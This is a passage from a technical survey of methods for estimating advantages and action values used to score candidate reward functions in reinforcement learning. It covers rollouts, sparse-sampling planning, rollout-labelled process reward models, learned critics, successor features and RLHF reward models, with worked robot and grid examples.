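The coefficients are also fixed numbers, which matters because Sakib shows that reducing noise in reward differences does not always reduce noise in quantities built from them. In a two-action example, sharing draws reduced the variance of reward differences by 9% but more than doubled the variance of the policy gradient, which multiplies the differences by other random quantities. Sakib also trained a tool-using agent with and without shared draws, with three runs for each design. Sharing raised final success under tool faults by an average of 5.1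 percentage points, but neither noise setting met Sakib's preregistered criterion for faster learning.

A longer-horizon score multiplies two estimated advantages, so it could have the same problem. The designer should share random draws between actions but not between the target policy's runs and the learner's, because sharing those would bias the product. It is also better to use new draws for each state, since errors that are correlated across states do not average out.

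### Working without resets

Scoring is still possible with a simulator that can only save and restore states it has already reached. The designer runs the learner, saves some of the states it visits and starts the rollouts from those states. If restoring a state also restores the random number generator, the designer must reseed the generator, or every repeat will be identical.

If the simulator can only restart from the beginning, the designer can run the learner for a random number of steps, take one random action and let the target policy finish the episode. Each episode gives a return for one action in one state. In a continuous environment the agent will never be in exactly that state again, so the designer cannot subtract one action's return from another's.

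The one-step score can still be estimated without bias. If the designer picks action a with probability q(a), the estimate of the state's contribution is the return multiplied by c(s, a)/q(a), where c(s, a) is the score's coefficient for that action. However, this estimate is very noisy, because the part of the return that the actions share no longer cancels. Suppose the robot is away, the learner acts at random and the candidate reward is 1 for moving. The coefficients are +1/8 and −1/8. Even if the two actions always returned 3.75 and 3.00, a single estimate would be either +0.94 or −0.75, while the correct contribution, before occupancy weighting, is 0.09.

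Subtracting a rough state value from the return before multiplying removes most of this noise, and it adds no bias if that value does not depend on the action. With a state value of 3.375, both outcomes in the example become exactly 0.09. The designer then needs a state value from another source, such as a learned critic.

This method still requires control over the agent's actions, which logged data do not allow.

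### The product of two occupancies

The ExpAdaRD score weights each state by d^L(s) · d^T(s), the learner's occupancy times the target policy's. Rollouts produce visited states but don't give the value of either occupancy. If the designer runs the learner and stops after each step with probability 1 − γ, the final state is a random draw from d^L. Averaging over such states accounts for d^L(s), but the designer still has to know d^T(s) for each sampled state.

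The designer can count visits in a small grid, but counting fails in large environments. If both policies spread evenly over a billion states, the designer would need about 32,000 visited states from each policy to expect a single match. Exact matches never happen in a continuous environment, where the occupancies become probability densities. The product of two densities depends on the choice of coordinates. For example, measuring speed on a logarithmic scale changes how much fast states count relative to slow ones, so it can change which candidate scores higher.

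One way to estimate the missing weight is to train a classifier. Comparing the target policy's states with the learner's seems natural, but it gives the ratio d^T(s)/d^L(s). Weighting the learner's states by this ratio cancels d^L and leaves only the target policy's occupancy. To recover d^T itself, the designer has to compare the target policy's states with draws from a reference distribution u whose density is known. With equal numbers of both, an ideal classifier assigns a state the probability

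p(s) = d^T(s) / (d^T(s) + u(s))

of coming from the target policy, so d^T(s) = u(s) · p(s)/(1 − p(s)). This keeps the original score, but it works poorly with many dimensions. Random settings of a robot's joints look nothing like a robot walking, so p(s) will be close to 1 for every state the target policy visits, and small errors in p(s) will produce huge errors in the weight.

Another option is state abstraction, in which the designer groups states and uses the share of time the target policy spends in the whole group as the weight. The paper on ExpAdaRD mentions an abstraction-based pipeline as a route to more complex environments. If the designer uses groups only for the weight, the advantages still come from the full simulator, which avoids the errors from planning in a small MDP. But the score then gives credit for correcting the learner in states the target policy never visits, if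 the policy visits other states in the same group.

The simplest option is to drop one of the weights, but the score then measures something different. The score includes the learner's occupancy because a policy-gradient learner changes its behaviour most where it spends most time. It also includes the target policy's occupancy, since mistakes affect the performance measure J only where the target policy goes. The robot example shows how dropping a weight affects the two candidates compared earlier, for a learner that acts at random.

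| Weights kept | Reward of 1 for moving while away | Reward of 0.2 for staying docked |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.0156 | 0.0125 |
| Learner's only | 0.0625 | 0.0167 |
| Target policy's only | 0.0234 | 0.0375 |

Keeping only the learner's weight preserves the order here, but keeping only the target policy's weight reverses it because that policy is docked three quarters of the time.

There is a case for keeping only the target policy's weight if the learner uses a natural policy gradient, a variant that rescales each update. For a softmax policy, the rescaled step changes θ(s, a) by the learning rate times the advantage, with no occupancy in front. Repeating the derivation of the score with this step gives

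Σ_s d^T(s) Σ_a π^L(a | s) · [ A^T(s, a) − A^T(s, π^L) ] · A^L_h(s, a)

This version needs only states sampled from the target policy, and it no longer squares the learner's action probabilities. However, it assumes that the learner gets accurate advantages even in states it rarely visits, so it can overrate rewards in states the learner does not yet reach.

### Planning without a target policy

Rollouts need a policy to follow after the first action. If the designer has no good policy, the simulator has to supply the optimal values as well. Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2002), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, showed how to do this with sparse sampling, which builds a random look-ahead tree from the state of interest. For each of the k actions, the simulator draws C next states, and the same procedure repeats from each of them down to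 a depth of H:

Q̂_h(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · (1/C) Σᵢ max_b Q̂_{h−1}(s′ᵢ, b),  with Q̂₀ = 0

Suppose the robot is away, C = 4, and three of every four sampled attempts to dock succeed. A tree of depth 2 estimates the value of moving as 0.6 and the value of staying as 0. At depth 3 the estimates are 1.2 and 0.48. Both are far below the true values of 3.75 and 3.00, but the difference between them is 0.72, close to the true 0.75. The rewards beyond the tree's depth are nearly the same for both actions, so they mostly cancel when one value is subtracted from the other. Estimating an advantage can therefore require a much shallower tree than estimating a value.

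The number of simulator calls does not depend on the number of states because, as in the plug-in approach, the recursion needs only the average value of the next state. But it grows exponentially with depth, in proportion to (kC)^H. With four actions and ten samples per action, a tree takes 40 calls at depth 1, 1,640 at depth 2, 65,640 at depth 3 and 105 million at depth 5. From a cell twelve moves from the goal in the four-room grid, a tree must be 13 levels deep to contain any reward, which takes more than 10²⁰ calls.

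The sample size in the proof is far larger. Its formula for estimating the robot's action values to within 0.5 with 95% confidence gives a depth of 21 and 5.5 million samples per action at every node. That is about 10¹⁴⁸ simulator calls for a problem with two states.

Kearns and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the computation. Sampling less at deeper levels, where discounting makes errors matter less, reduces the running time to its square root. Merging copies of the same state at the same level limits the number of nodes there to the number of reachable states, which is two for the robot. If the designer has a rough value function, using it in place of the zeros at the bottom of the tree allows fewer levels.

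No method can avoid exponential growth in every environment. Kearns and colleagues prove this with a binary tree of depth H in which the only reward is at one randomly chosen leaf. Any planner must search on the order of 2^H branches to find the reward. This tree is an extreme form of the sparse-reward tasks for which people design rewards.

Advantages are easier to estimate in environments with more structure. *Graph Sparse Sampling* (2026) reuses sampled states across branches, and its guaranteed bound grows only polynomially with the horizon. The guarantee requires enough overlap between the possible next states from different states. In the binary tree, different branches never share a state, so there is nothing to reuse. On three continuous-control benchmarks, the method matched or outperformed tree-based planners, often with less planning time.

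### Reasoning steps in language models

The largest use of rollout estimates is in training language models to solve mathematics problems. The state is the problem plus the steps written so far, an action is the next step, and a program checks the final answer. Resets are trivial because a model can continue from any partial solution. Each action only adds a step to the text, so the only randomness comes from the policy that writes the rest.

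Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, used rollouts to train a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. Earlier process reward models relied on human labels. The team instead had a 7-billion-parameter model, the "completer", finish each partial solution eight times. The soft label for a step is the share of these completions that reach the right answer, which estimates the step's action value under the completer. The hard label is 1 if any of the eight reaches it and 0 otherwise. The team labelled about 170,000 solutions to grade-school problems (GSM8K) and 270,000 to competition problems (MATH), and trained the reward model on the hard labels.

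Reinforcement learning with these step scores raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. Using a reward model that judged only whole solutions raised it to 81.8% and 31.3%.

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argued in *Rewarding Progress* that the reward for a step should be its advantage, not its action value. A useless step still has a high action value if the solution was already going well. Since adding a step has only one possible outcome, the advantage is the success rate after the step minus the success rate before it.

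They also argued that these success rates should come from a separate policy, the prover. Adding the learner's own advantages to its reward doesn't help, because a policy-gradient update already uses them. The prover's advantages are close to zero if it is so weak that it fails from every state, or so strong that it succeeds from every state. One family of provers makes K attempts with the learner's policy and keeps the best. With a perfect checker, this raises a success rate of q to 1 − (1 − q)^K. The next table applies this formula to two invented choices, each between a worse and a better step.

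| Attempts K | Gap when success rates are 10% and 30% | Gap when they are 60% and 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.03 |
| 32 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

The better step stays ahead, but the size of its lead depends heavily on the prover, so changing the prover can change which candidate reward scores higher. Suppose one candidate favours the better step in the first choice, and another favours the better step by the same amount in the second. If all other weights are equal, the second candidate scores higher with a single attempt, and the first scores higher with a best-of-4 prover.

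Setlur and colleagues trained "process advantage verifiers" to predict the prover's advantages, using Gemma models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. When the verifiers guided search with the 2-billion-parameter model, best-of-4 provers worked better than best-of-2 or best-of-32. In reinforcement learning, adding the predicted advantages to the outcome reward made training five to six times more sample-efficient and raised accuracy by more than 6%. A 2-billion-parameter prover was the better choice even for the 9-billion-parameter learner, so a useful prover can be weaker than the learner.

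These results support using advantages as a training reward. They do not test whether an advantage-based score ranks other rewards correctly, and the gain in sample efficiency does not count the rollouts used for labelling.

Setlur and colleagues also varied how they divided the rollouts. They found it better to cover more solutions when the budget was small and to run more completions from each partial solution when it was larger. The second result differs from the rule of one rollout per action in the first part of this section because a verifier must learn accurate values for individual steps, while a score only averages over them.

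### Noise and policy dependence in rollout labels

Eight completions give only a rough estimate of a step's success rate. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees only that the estimate is within 0.48 of the true rate with 95% confidence. If two steps have true success rates of 50% and 60%, with eight completions each, the worse one gets the higher estimate 25% of the time, and the two tie 18% of the time.

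Hard labels discard even more information. A step from which the completer succeeds only 10% of the time still has a 57% chance of a positive label, and steps with 50% and 90% success rates almost always get the same label. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) models this process and concludes that positive labels are least reliable when few completions succeed.

Running more completions does not remove other errors. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, trained reward models on labels from rollouts, a language model acting as judge, or humans. They tested how well each model found the first wrong step in a solution, using ProcessBench, and how well it chose the best of eight solutions.

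| Source of labels | Labelled solutions | ProcessBench score (F1) | Accuracy, best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Rollouts, Zhang and colleagues' data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Language-model judge, same solutions | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Humans | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Human labels were best for finding errors, even though they made up the smallest dataset. Rollout labels did better than human labels on GSM8K (74.0 against 68.2) but much worse on the olympiad-level problems of Omni-MATH (19.8 against 44.3). Using the reward models to choose among eight solutions nearly reversed the order, but the differences were small, and no reward model did better than a majority vote, which scored 66.2%.

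Zhang and colleagues explain that rollouts measure the chance of eventual success, not whether a step is correct. A completer can recover from a wrong step or fail after a right one. They kept only solutions where the rollouts and the judge agreed on where the error was, which left about 40% of the data. The resulting model did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the judge's labels.

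*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared hard labels from eight completions with human judgements, using seven Qwen models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The labels agreed with the human ones only 61% to 67% of the time, and larger models did no better. The 32-billion-parameter model reached 63%, compared with 66% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics. A capable model often corrects an earlier mistake as it completes the solution, so the mistaken step gets a positive label.

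Xie and colleagues had another language model find these self-corrections and count the affected completions as failures. Agreement with the human labels rose to 67–71%. A reward model trained on the filtered labels scored 44.3 on ProcessBench, up from 30.4, and further training that revised doubtful labels raised the score to 57.4.

Only part of this criticism applies to advantage-based scores. A designer who wants to know whether a step is correct should not count a solution that succeeds because the completer fixed the step later. But an advantage is defined by what a particular policy does next. If the target policy would also fix the mistake, the step does little harm under that policy, and filtering out self-corrections would make the estimated advantages wrong. The labels are misleading when the completer differs from the target policy, for example when a small model is used in place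 of a large one to save computation. More completions cannot correct that error, because they only measure the wrong policy's values more precisely.

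## Learned critics in place of exact values

A rollout estimate applies only to the state where the rollout started, and it requires a simulator that can return to that state. A critic is a function, usually a neural network, trained to predict values. It can learn from ordinary episodes or logged data, and it estimates the value of any action in any state. But its errors are systematic, and the usual measures of fit can fail to detect the errors that matter most for an advantage.

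### Three ways to fit a critic

The simplest method is regression on returns. The designer runs the target policy, records the discounted return G that followed each action, and chooses the critic's weights w to minimise the average of

(Q_w(s, a) − G)²

The return is right on average, so it doesn't bias the critic, but it has high variance because it includes the randomness of every later step in the episode. If every reward has independent noise with a variance of 1 and γ = 0.95, the return has a variance of 1/(1 − 0.95²) ≈ 10.3.

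Temporal-difference learning uses the critic's own prediction in place of most of the return. The target becomes

r + γ Q_w(s′, a′)

where a′ is the action the target policy takes in the next state. If the next state is predictable, the variance in the example falls to 1. Learning from one's own predictions is called bootstrapping, and it introduces bias. If the critic overestimates the next value by 2, the target is too high by 1.9. Pan, Gürtler and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Advantage Estimation*, also point out that rewards spread back only one step at a time, which is slow when they are sparse. Adding up n real rewards before using the critic's prediction speeds this up and reduces the bias, but increases the variance.

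Fitted Q evaluation applies the same idea to a fixed set of stored transitions (s, a, r, s′). In each round, the designer uses the current critic Q_k to compute a target for every transition,

y = r + γ Σ_b π^T(b | s′) Q_k(s′, b)

and fits the next critic to these targets. The target policy π^T enters only through the formula, so the data can come from any other policy.

The main problem with stored data is poor coverage. Suppose a log of the robot's behaviour contains no attempts to dock. The critic's value for moving while away then depends on how the network generalises. If the network predicts 10, the target for staying while away becomes 0.8 × 10 = 8, although the true value is 3. The estimated advantage of staying is then −2 instead of −0.75. *SMAC* (2026) notes a related danger: when an agent improves its policy using a critic, the policy can learn to choose bad actions whose values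 the critic has misjudged.

Scoring a reward requires values for actions that a good policy never takes, such as leaving the dock. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) formalises the problem that fitting the returns of the actions taken leaves the values of the other actions undetermined.

### Small differences between large values

Even with good coverage, advantages are harder to learn than values. In the last section's example, ten moves from the goal in the four-room grid, the right step is worth only 0.58 more than the wrong one, while the values themselves are about 5.99 and 5.40. Suppose values across the grid have a standard deviation of 2, and the critic's errors are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 0.6. The critic then explains 1 − 0.6²/2² = 91% of the variance in the values, which would normally count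 as a good fit. But it ranks the wrong step above the right one with probability

N(−0.58 / (0.6 × √2)) = N(−0.69) ≈ 25%

A critic that ignored the action could fit even better. If the data contain both steps equally often and the gap is 0.58 everywhere, predicting the average value in each state gives errors of only 0.29. This critic explains 98% of the variance but has no information about which action is better. Training on squared error favors such critics because most of the possible reduction in error comes from telling good states from bad ones.

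In practice, a learned critic usually makes similar errors for different actions in the same state, and those errors cancel in an advantage. How well the critic fits returns does not show how much of its error cancels.

The problem gets worse as time steps get shorter. If each move in the grid took a tenth of the time, a wrong step would cost only 0.061, and the critic with errors of 0.6 would misorder the two steps 47% of the time. Baird (1993), in *Advantage Updating*, addressed this by learning a state value and a rescaled advantage:

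A(s, a) = ( E[ R + γ^Δt V(s′) ] − V(s) ) / Δt

Here Δt is the length of the time step and R is the reward collected during it. Dividing by Δt stops the advantages from shrinking towards zero as the time step gets shorter. In the grid, the loss from a wrong step would be 0.58 at the original step length and 0.61 at a tenth of it. Harmon, Baird and Klopf found in *Advantage Updating Applied to a Differential Game* that the method converged faster than Q-learning in all their simulations. It converged whatever the length of the time step, while Q-learning failed when the steps became small.

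The rescaling makes the differences easier for a network to represent, but it also multiplies the noise in sampled targets, so it doesn't reduce the number of samples needed to tell two actions apart. It also doesn't change the ranking of candidates by the one-step score, because every target advantage is divided by the same constant.

### Learning advantages directly

Pan and colleagues proposed fitting advantages without first learning action values. They show that advantages can't be learned by bootstrapping from other advantages alone. Suppose an agent chooses between two states, each with only one available action. That action gives a reward of 1 in the first state and 0 in the second. The advantage in both states is zero because there is only one action, and choosing between the states brings no immediate reward. The targets therefore contain no information about which choice was better.

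Their method, direct advantage estimation, instead fits a function Â to whole returns by minimizing the average squared difference between the return and the discounted sum of Â along the episode. Â must average to zero in each state when weighted by the policy's action probabilities. Pan and colleagues prove that the solution equals the true advantage for every state and action the policy can reach.

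They also argue that advantages are easier to learn because they change less as the policy improves. In a small version of the game Breakout, they estimated advantages and action values by simulation for 3,072 state-action pairs during training, and the advantages changed less. They expect less benefit in tree-like environments, where different actions lead to completely different futures.

The original method requires data from the policy whose advantages it estimates, a limitation that *Skill or Luck?* (2024) addresses by separating the effect of the agent's actions from the luck of the transitions:

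G = V(s₀) + Σₜ γᵗ [ A(sₜ, aₜ) + B(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ]

B is the discounted value of the next state minus its expected discounted value. Suppose the robot fails to dock once, succeeds at the second attempt and then stays. Its return is 0.8² × 5 = 3.2. The target policy chose every action, so all the advantages are zero. The failure contributes 3 − 3.75 = −0.75 and the success contributes 0.8 × (4 − 3.75) = 0.2. Adding these to the starting value of 3.75 gives the return of 3.2. A critic that didn't separate out luck might attribute the lost 0.75 to the robot's first action.

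Estimating B requires a model of the possible next states. In *Direct Advantage Estimation for Scalable and Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pan and Schölkopf (2026) reduced the computation this takes by predicting a compressed description of the next observation. On 47 Atari games, their agent performed about as well as Rainbow, an established value-based agent, with 10% of the data. This shows that the method is useful for training, but game scores do not measure the accuracy of the advantages.

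Their uniqueness guarantee also has a gap that matters for scoring. If the data include every history the target policy can produce, the solution is unique on those histories. But a deterministic target policy never takes its worse actions, so the guarantee covers only actions whose advantage is zero by definition. To learn the advantage of −2.00 for leaving the dock, the designer still needs data in which some robot leaves it.

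### Testing critics against ground truth

Researchers can check a critic by running many rollouts from the same state and comparing the average return with the critic's prediction. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) ran an early version of this check in *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, using agents learning to walk in simulation. Their value networks had low error on their training targets, even on new data, but on the Walker2d task the predictions differed from the true values by about 50%.

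The critics were still useful for training. Agents trained without one earned just over a tenth as much reward. An inaccurate critic can help because a policy-gradient method can subtract any function of the state from the return without changing the average gradient, so even a rough value estimate reduces noise. The one-step score also tolerates errors in the current state's value. But computing an action's advantage from the critic's value of the next state requires that value to be accurate, because different actions lead to different next states and the errors there may not cancel.

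Language models are a simple case because adding a given reasoning step always produces the same next state. *Improving Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) therefore estimates the advantages of several candidate steps by applying a state-value critic after each one and subtracting the average value. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) tested whether such a critic can tell the steps apart. They trained DeepSeekMath 7B on competition mathematics problems with PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, and compared PPO's value network with ground truth from 256 rollouts per state.

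The value networks were good by the usual measure, explaining 70% to 90% of the variance in returns across tasks. The share of predictions within 0.05 of the ground truth rose to 65% over training. Kazemnejad and colleagues then sampled five possible next steps from the same state and checked whether the network gave the best one the highest value. For most of training, its accuracy was only slightly above the 20% expected by chance.

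Most reasoning steps in the data hardly changed the chance of success, so the best of five steps is sometimes hard to identify even with 256 rollouts. But this can't explain the whole failure, because estimates from a few rollouts per step found the best step much more reliably. Those estimates were also within 0.05 of the ground truth 70% to 90% of the time.

More recent tests look for the causes. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, found that a critic's predictions stayed nearly flat along a solution while the success rate of rollouts jumped. The critic could still distinguish successful solutions from failed ones. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics problems with a reward only at the end, so every state in a solution had the same training target, R. The average squared error over a solution then splits into two parts:

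average of (vₜ − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + variance of vₜ

Here vₜ is the prediction at step t and v̄ is the average prediction. For a successful solution with R = 1 and predictions of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the parts are 0.25 and 0.06. The second part penalises any variation in the predictions within a solution, even when the chance of success really did change. With unlimited data this would not matter, because regression on returns would recover the true values. In practice the critic is trained on few continuations from each partial solution, and neighbouring states are so similar that their updates largely repeat each other.

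Li and colleagues applied the critic's loss to only three well-separated states in each solution. This reduced the squared error by 36% at 30% of the way through a solution, 11% at 60% and 21% at 90%. They also trained critics in FrozenLake, a grid with holes and a goal, where the true values are available. With the same training settings, the critics' predictions were smoother and less accurate on larger grids. A critic that works in a small test environment may therefore fail in the larger one the designer needs it for.

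*Double Horizon Model-Based Policy Optimization* (2025) found that, on five simulated control tasks, critics that also trained on rollouts from a learned model were more accurate than those that trained only on stored experience. The ground truth was 2,048 real rollouts for each of 256 state-action pairs. This check took more than 500,000 rollouts per task, although the agent had trained for only 100,000 steps.

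A critic can have large errors in its values but small errors in its advantages. *Stein Variational Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested critics that predict a range of returns on HalfCheetah, a simulated running task. For three methods, only 0% to 5% of the actual returns fell inside the interval that should have held 80% of them. Correcting for the difference between the average prediction and the average return raised that share to between 92% and 97%. Most of the failure therefore came from an overall shift, which the paper attributes to the deliberately cautious targets used in training. A shift that is the same for every action would cancel in an advantage, but the test did not compare actions.

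Moghaddasi tested four trained critics in a simulated wildfire, where eight firefighting agents each choose one of 20 actions at every step. The simulator can replay any moment with a different action and the same random events. He compared the advantages the critics predicted with the results of replaying each action to the end of the episode. The critics explained about 90% of the variance in returns, but their predicted advantages were 9 to 42 times too large. Noise in the replays can only make the measured advantages look larger, so the true overestimate is higher.

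If all advantages were too large by the same factor, the one-step score would still rank candidates correctly, but ExpRD would not, because its hinge loss compares gaps directly. But the critics also ranked the 20 actions almost identically for ground crews, bulldozers and aircraft, even though these agents do different jobs. They had done so before training too, which suggests that they had learned little about individual actions. Even 256 replays per action were too noisy to show whether the rankings were wrong.

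The training results were consistent with the critic's advantages being poor. Agents trained with them did no better than agents that all received the same team reward. Agents rewarded for the immediate effect of their own firefighting, measured by replaying one step, reduced the average burn score from 26.6% to 20.9%.

### One critic for many rewards

An ordinary critic predicts values under one reward function, so the designer would need to train a new critic for each candidate to estimate values at longer horizons. This is unnecessary if the candidates are built from the same features.

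Suppose every candidate is a weighted sum of d features, R(s, a) = w · f(s, a). The successor features of a policy are the expected discounted totals of these features after a given first action:

ψ_h(s, a) = E[ f(s₀, a₀) + γ f(s₁, a₁) + … + γʰ f(s_h, a_h) ]

The candidate's action value is w · ψ_h(s, a), and its optimality gap is

δ_h(s, a) = w · [ ψ_h(s, π(s)) − ψ_h(s, a) ]

Devidze et al. and Sowerby et al. both rely on this linearity. The designer needs to estimate ψ_h only once for each policy and horizon, and can then score any new candidate by changing w.

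For the robot, take one feature that counts moves while away and another that counts stays while docked. Under the target policy, with no limit on the horizon, the successor features are:

| State | First action | Moves while away | Stays while docked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Away | Stay | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| Away | Move | 1.25 | 3.75 |
| Docked | Stay | 0 | 5.00 |
| Docked | Move | 1.00 | 3.00 |

The task reward has weights (0, 1), so its action values are the last column. The faulty reward from the earlier section gives 1 for moving while away and 0.1 for staying docked. Under it, leaving the dock is worth 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.3 and staying is worth 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. The difference is the +0.8 advantage that violated the invariance constraint, and finding it this way doesn't require solving any new equations.

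The designer can learn successor features with any of the three methods for fitting a critic, by replacing the reward with the features. The estimates therefore have the same problems with variance, bootstrapping and coverage, but all candidates share the same feature errors. If the estimated features are wrong by e, a candidate's value is wrong by w · e. The difference between two candidates' values is wrong by (w₁ − w₂) · e, so the errors largely cancel when w₁ and w₂ are close.

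The method also fits the Room rewards in Devidze and colleagues' ExpAdaRD experiments. Each is an exact weighted sum of 40 features, one for each combination of ten blocks and four actions. The ExpAdaRD score is linear in the candidate reward, so for a fixed learner and target policy it is a weighted sum of 40 numbers, even at longer horizons. The designer has to recompute those numbers when the learner's policy changes.

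Rewards outside the span of the features can only be approximated. For example, a penalty for leaving the dock cannot be built from the robot's two features, and the closest weighted sum is zero everywhere. If the weighted sum differs from the true candidate by at most ε in any state, the action value is wrong by at most ε(1 − γ^(h+1))/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.1, this bound is 0.45 at h = 4 and 2 with no limit on the horizon. The error in a gap can be twice as large.

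### Forward-backward representations

Successor features require the designer to choose the features and the policy in advance. Forward-backward representations learn the features from reward-free data, together with a family of policies for different rewards. They consist of two networks, F and B, whose outputs are vectors with d entries. Training makes their product approximate the number of future visits to each state and action:

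F(s, a, z) · B(s′, a′) ≈ m_z(s′, a′ | s, a) / ρ(s′, a′)

Here m_z is the expected discounted number of visits to (s′, a′) when the agent starts with action a in state s and then follows policy π_z. ρ is the share of the data at (s′, a′). The vector z labels the policy π_z, which always takes the action with the highest F(s, a, z) · z.

To use a new reward R, the designer averages R(s, a) B(s, a) over the data to get a vector z_R. Multiplying the number of visits by the reward and adding up then gives the action value of any policy in the family:

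Q(s, a) ≈ F(s, a, z) · z_R

Setting z = z_R gives a policy intended to be optimal for R without further training, an approach called zero-shot reinforcement learning. To score a candidate reward, the designer would compute F(s, a, z_task) · z_candidate, which estimates the task policy's action values under that candidate. The same networks could therefore supply the target policy, its advantages under the task reward and its values under each candidate. Handling ExpRD's finite horizons would require separate networks or, as a rough substitute, lower discount factors.

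The main limit is the number of dimensions in the representation, d. For the robot, the full table of future visits has four rows and four columns, and no column is a combination of the others, so a representation needs four dimensions to give exact values for every reward. With two, it could reproduce the successor features in the table above but would not capture the penalty for leaving the dock. In a large environment, d is far smaller than the number of states and actions, so some rewards will always be poorly represented.

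Zero-shot methods are usually judged by how well the resulting policy performs on rewards not used in training. This is a weak test for scoring, because performance depends only on which action ranks first in the states the policy visits. A policy can perform well even if the predicted gaps are several times too large or the other actions are in the wrong order. A more relevant test would be to estimate the gaps for a few unseen candidates with rollouts and compare them with the predictions before scoring the rest.

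When a reward is sparse, a random sample may contain few transitions that reach the goal. If the designer estimates z_R from a sample with only ten, the length of z_R has a standard error of about 32%. An error in length does not change the policy for a reward with a single goal, but it changes every gap in ExpRD's hinge loss.

### Reusing the critic of an agent in training

An agent that is already training often has a critic, and reusing it for scoring would avoid fitting another. Whether this works depends on the policy and reward for which the critic predicts values. In most actor-critic methods, these are the learner's current policy and the reward used for training.

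The ExpAdaRD score requires the target policy's advantages under the task reward. The agent's critic supplies these if the agent trained on the task reward and its current policy is good enough to serve as the target. The critic may still be inaccurate for actions that the agent has stopped taking. If the critic predicts only state values, as in PPO, the designer also needs a simulator or learned model to find out where each action leads.

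At longer horizons, the score also needs the learner's advantages under the candidate. A critic trained on that candidate evaluates the right policy and reward, but it normally estimates the sum of rewards over the whole future instead of over h steps. At h = 1, the score needs only the candidate's immediate rewards, so this critic is not needed.

A bad candidate can look good if the critic is trained on the candidate instead of the task reward. Suppose an agent has learned the optimal policy for the faulty robot reward, which is to shuttle in and out of the dock. Its critic correctly estimates that leaving the dock is better than staying by 0.4 under this reward. Under the task reward and the target policy, leaving is worse by 2.00. The next table shows the one-step scores for a learner that acts at random, with the same occupancy weights in both columns.

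| Candidate | Score with the correct advantages | Score with the faulty reward's critic |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 0.0625 | −0.0125 |
| Faulty reward | 0.0219 | 0.0118 |

The candidates' order reverses, and the task reward gets a negative score. The score now measures how well each candidate agrees with the faulty reward, so a more accurate critic would not help.

Potential-based shaping is an exception because it leaves a policy's advantages unchanged. A critic trained on a task reward shaped this way is therefore safe to reuse for the same policy, as long as the designer computes advantages within each state.

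For other candidates, the designer can store the task reward alongside the training reward and fit a second critic to the task reward. Fitted Q evaluation can fit this critic for the target policy using the learner's transitions. If the original critic uses successor features, the designer only needs to change the weights, as long as the policy that critic evaluates is also a suitable target.

The second critic can learn only from task rewards in the data. If the learner has never reached the goal, every stored task reward is zero, and a critic that predicts zero everywhere fits the data perfectly. All the target advantages are then zero, and so is every candidate's score. This is most likely early in training on a sparse task, when a better reward would help most. Demonstrations from a policy that reaches the goal would provide the missing rewards, but the data must also include worse actions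 for comparison.

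## Scoring reward models for language models

Reward models for language models avoid most of the difficulties described so far. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model answers a prompt, and a reward model trained on people's choices between answers gives the whole answer a single number. If a whole answer counts as one action, the episode ends after the answer, so there are no later states to simulate or predict, unlike with the process rewards for reasoning steps discussed earlier. Since the values are easy to estimate, the main question is whether an accurate score predicts the result of training.

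### An answer's advantage

The advantage of an answer y under a candidate reward R is

A(y) = R(y) − E[ R(y′) ]

where y′ is another answer from the learner's policy π to the same prompt. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) describes how GRPO, a common training algorithm, estimates this. GRPO samples a group of answers, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If all the rewards are equal, implementations set every advantage to zero, and the group has no effect on the policy through its rewards.

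*Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) points out that the average is noisy in groups of 8 or 16. Suppose a model solves a problem 10% of the time, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The exact advantage of a correct answer is 0.9, but a group of eight contains no correct answers 43% of the time. A designer who only wants a score can sample more answers, and with 100 the average has a standard error of 0.03.

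The designer also doesn't need a good target policy, because no further actions follow the answer. The objection that scoring requires a solved task therefore no longer applies. The designer still needs the task reward of the sampled answers, which has no formula when the task is to satisfy people.

For one prompt, the one-step ExpAdaRD score becomes

I(R) = Σ_y π(y)² Ā(y) A(y)

where Ā(y) is the answer's task reward minus the learner's average task reward. If the learner has a separate parameter for each answer, this is exactly the rate at which its average task reward starts to rise. The formula is impractical for long answers, because the probability of any particular one is tiny. The version for a natural policy gradient, from the section on rollouts, does not square the probability:

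Σ_y π(y) Ā(y) A(y) = Cov(R̄, R) = ρ · σ(R̄) · σ(R)

Here ρ is the correlation between the two rewards over the learner's answers, and σ is a standard deviation. Since σ(R̄) is the same for every candidate, a candidate scores well if it correlates with the task reward and assigns clearly different rewards to the answers the learner tends to give.

### Accuracy and reward variance

Developers usually judge a reward model by its ranking accuracy, the share of comparisons in which it gives the preferred answer the highest reward. This measure ignores how far apart the rewards are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) showed that this separation can matter more than accuracy.

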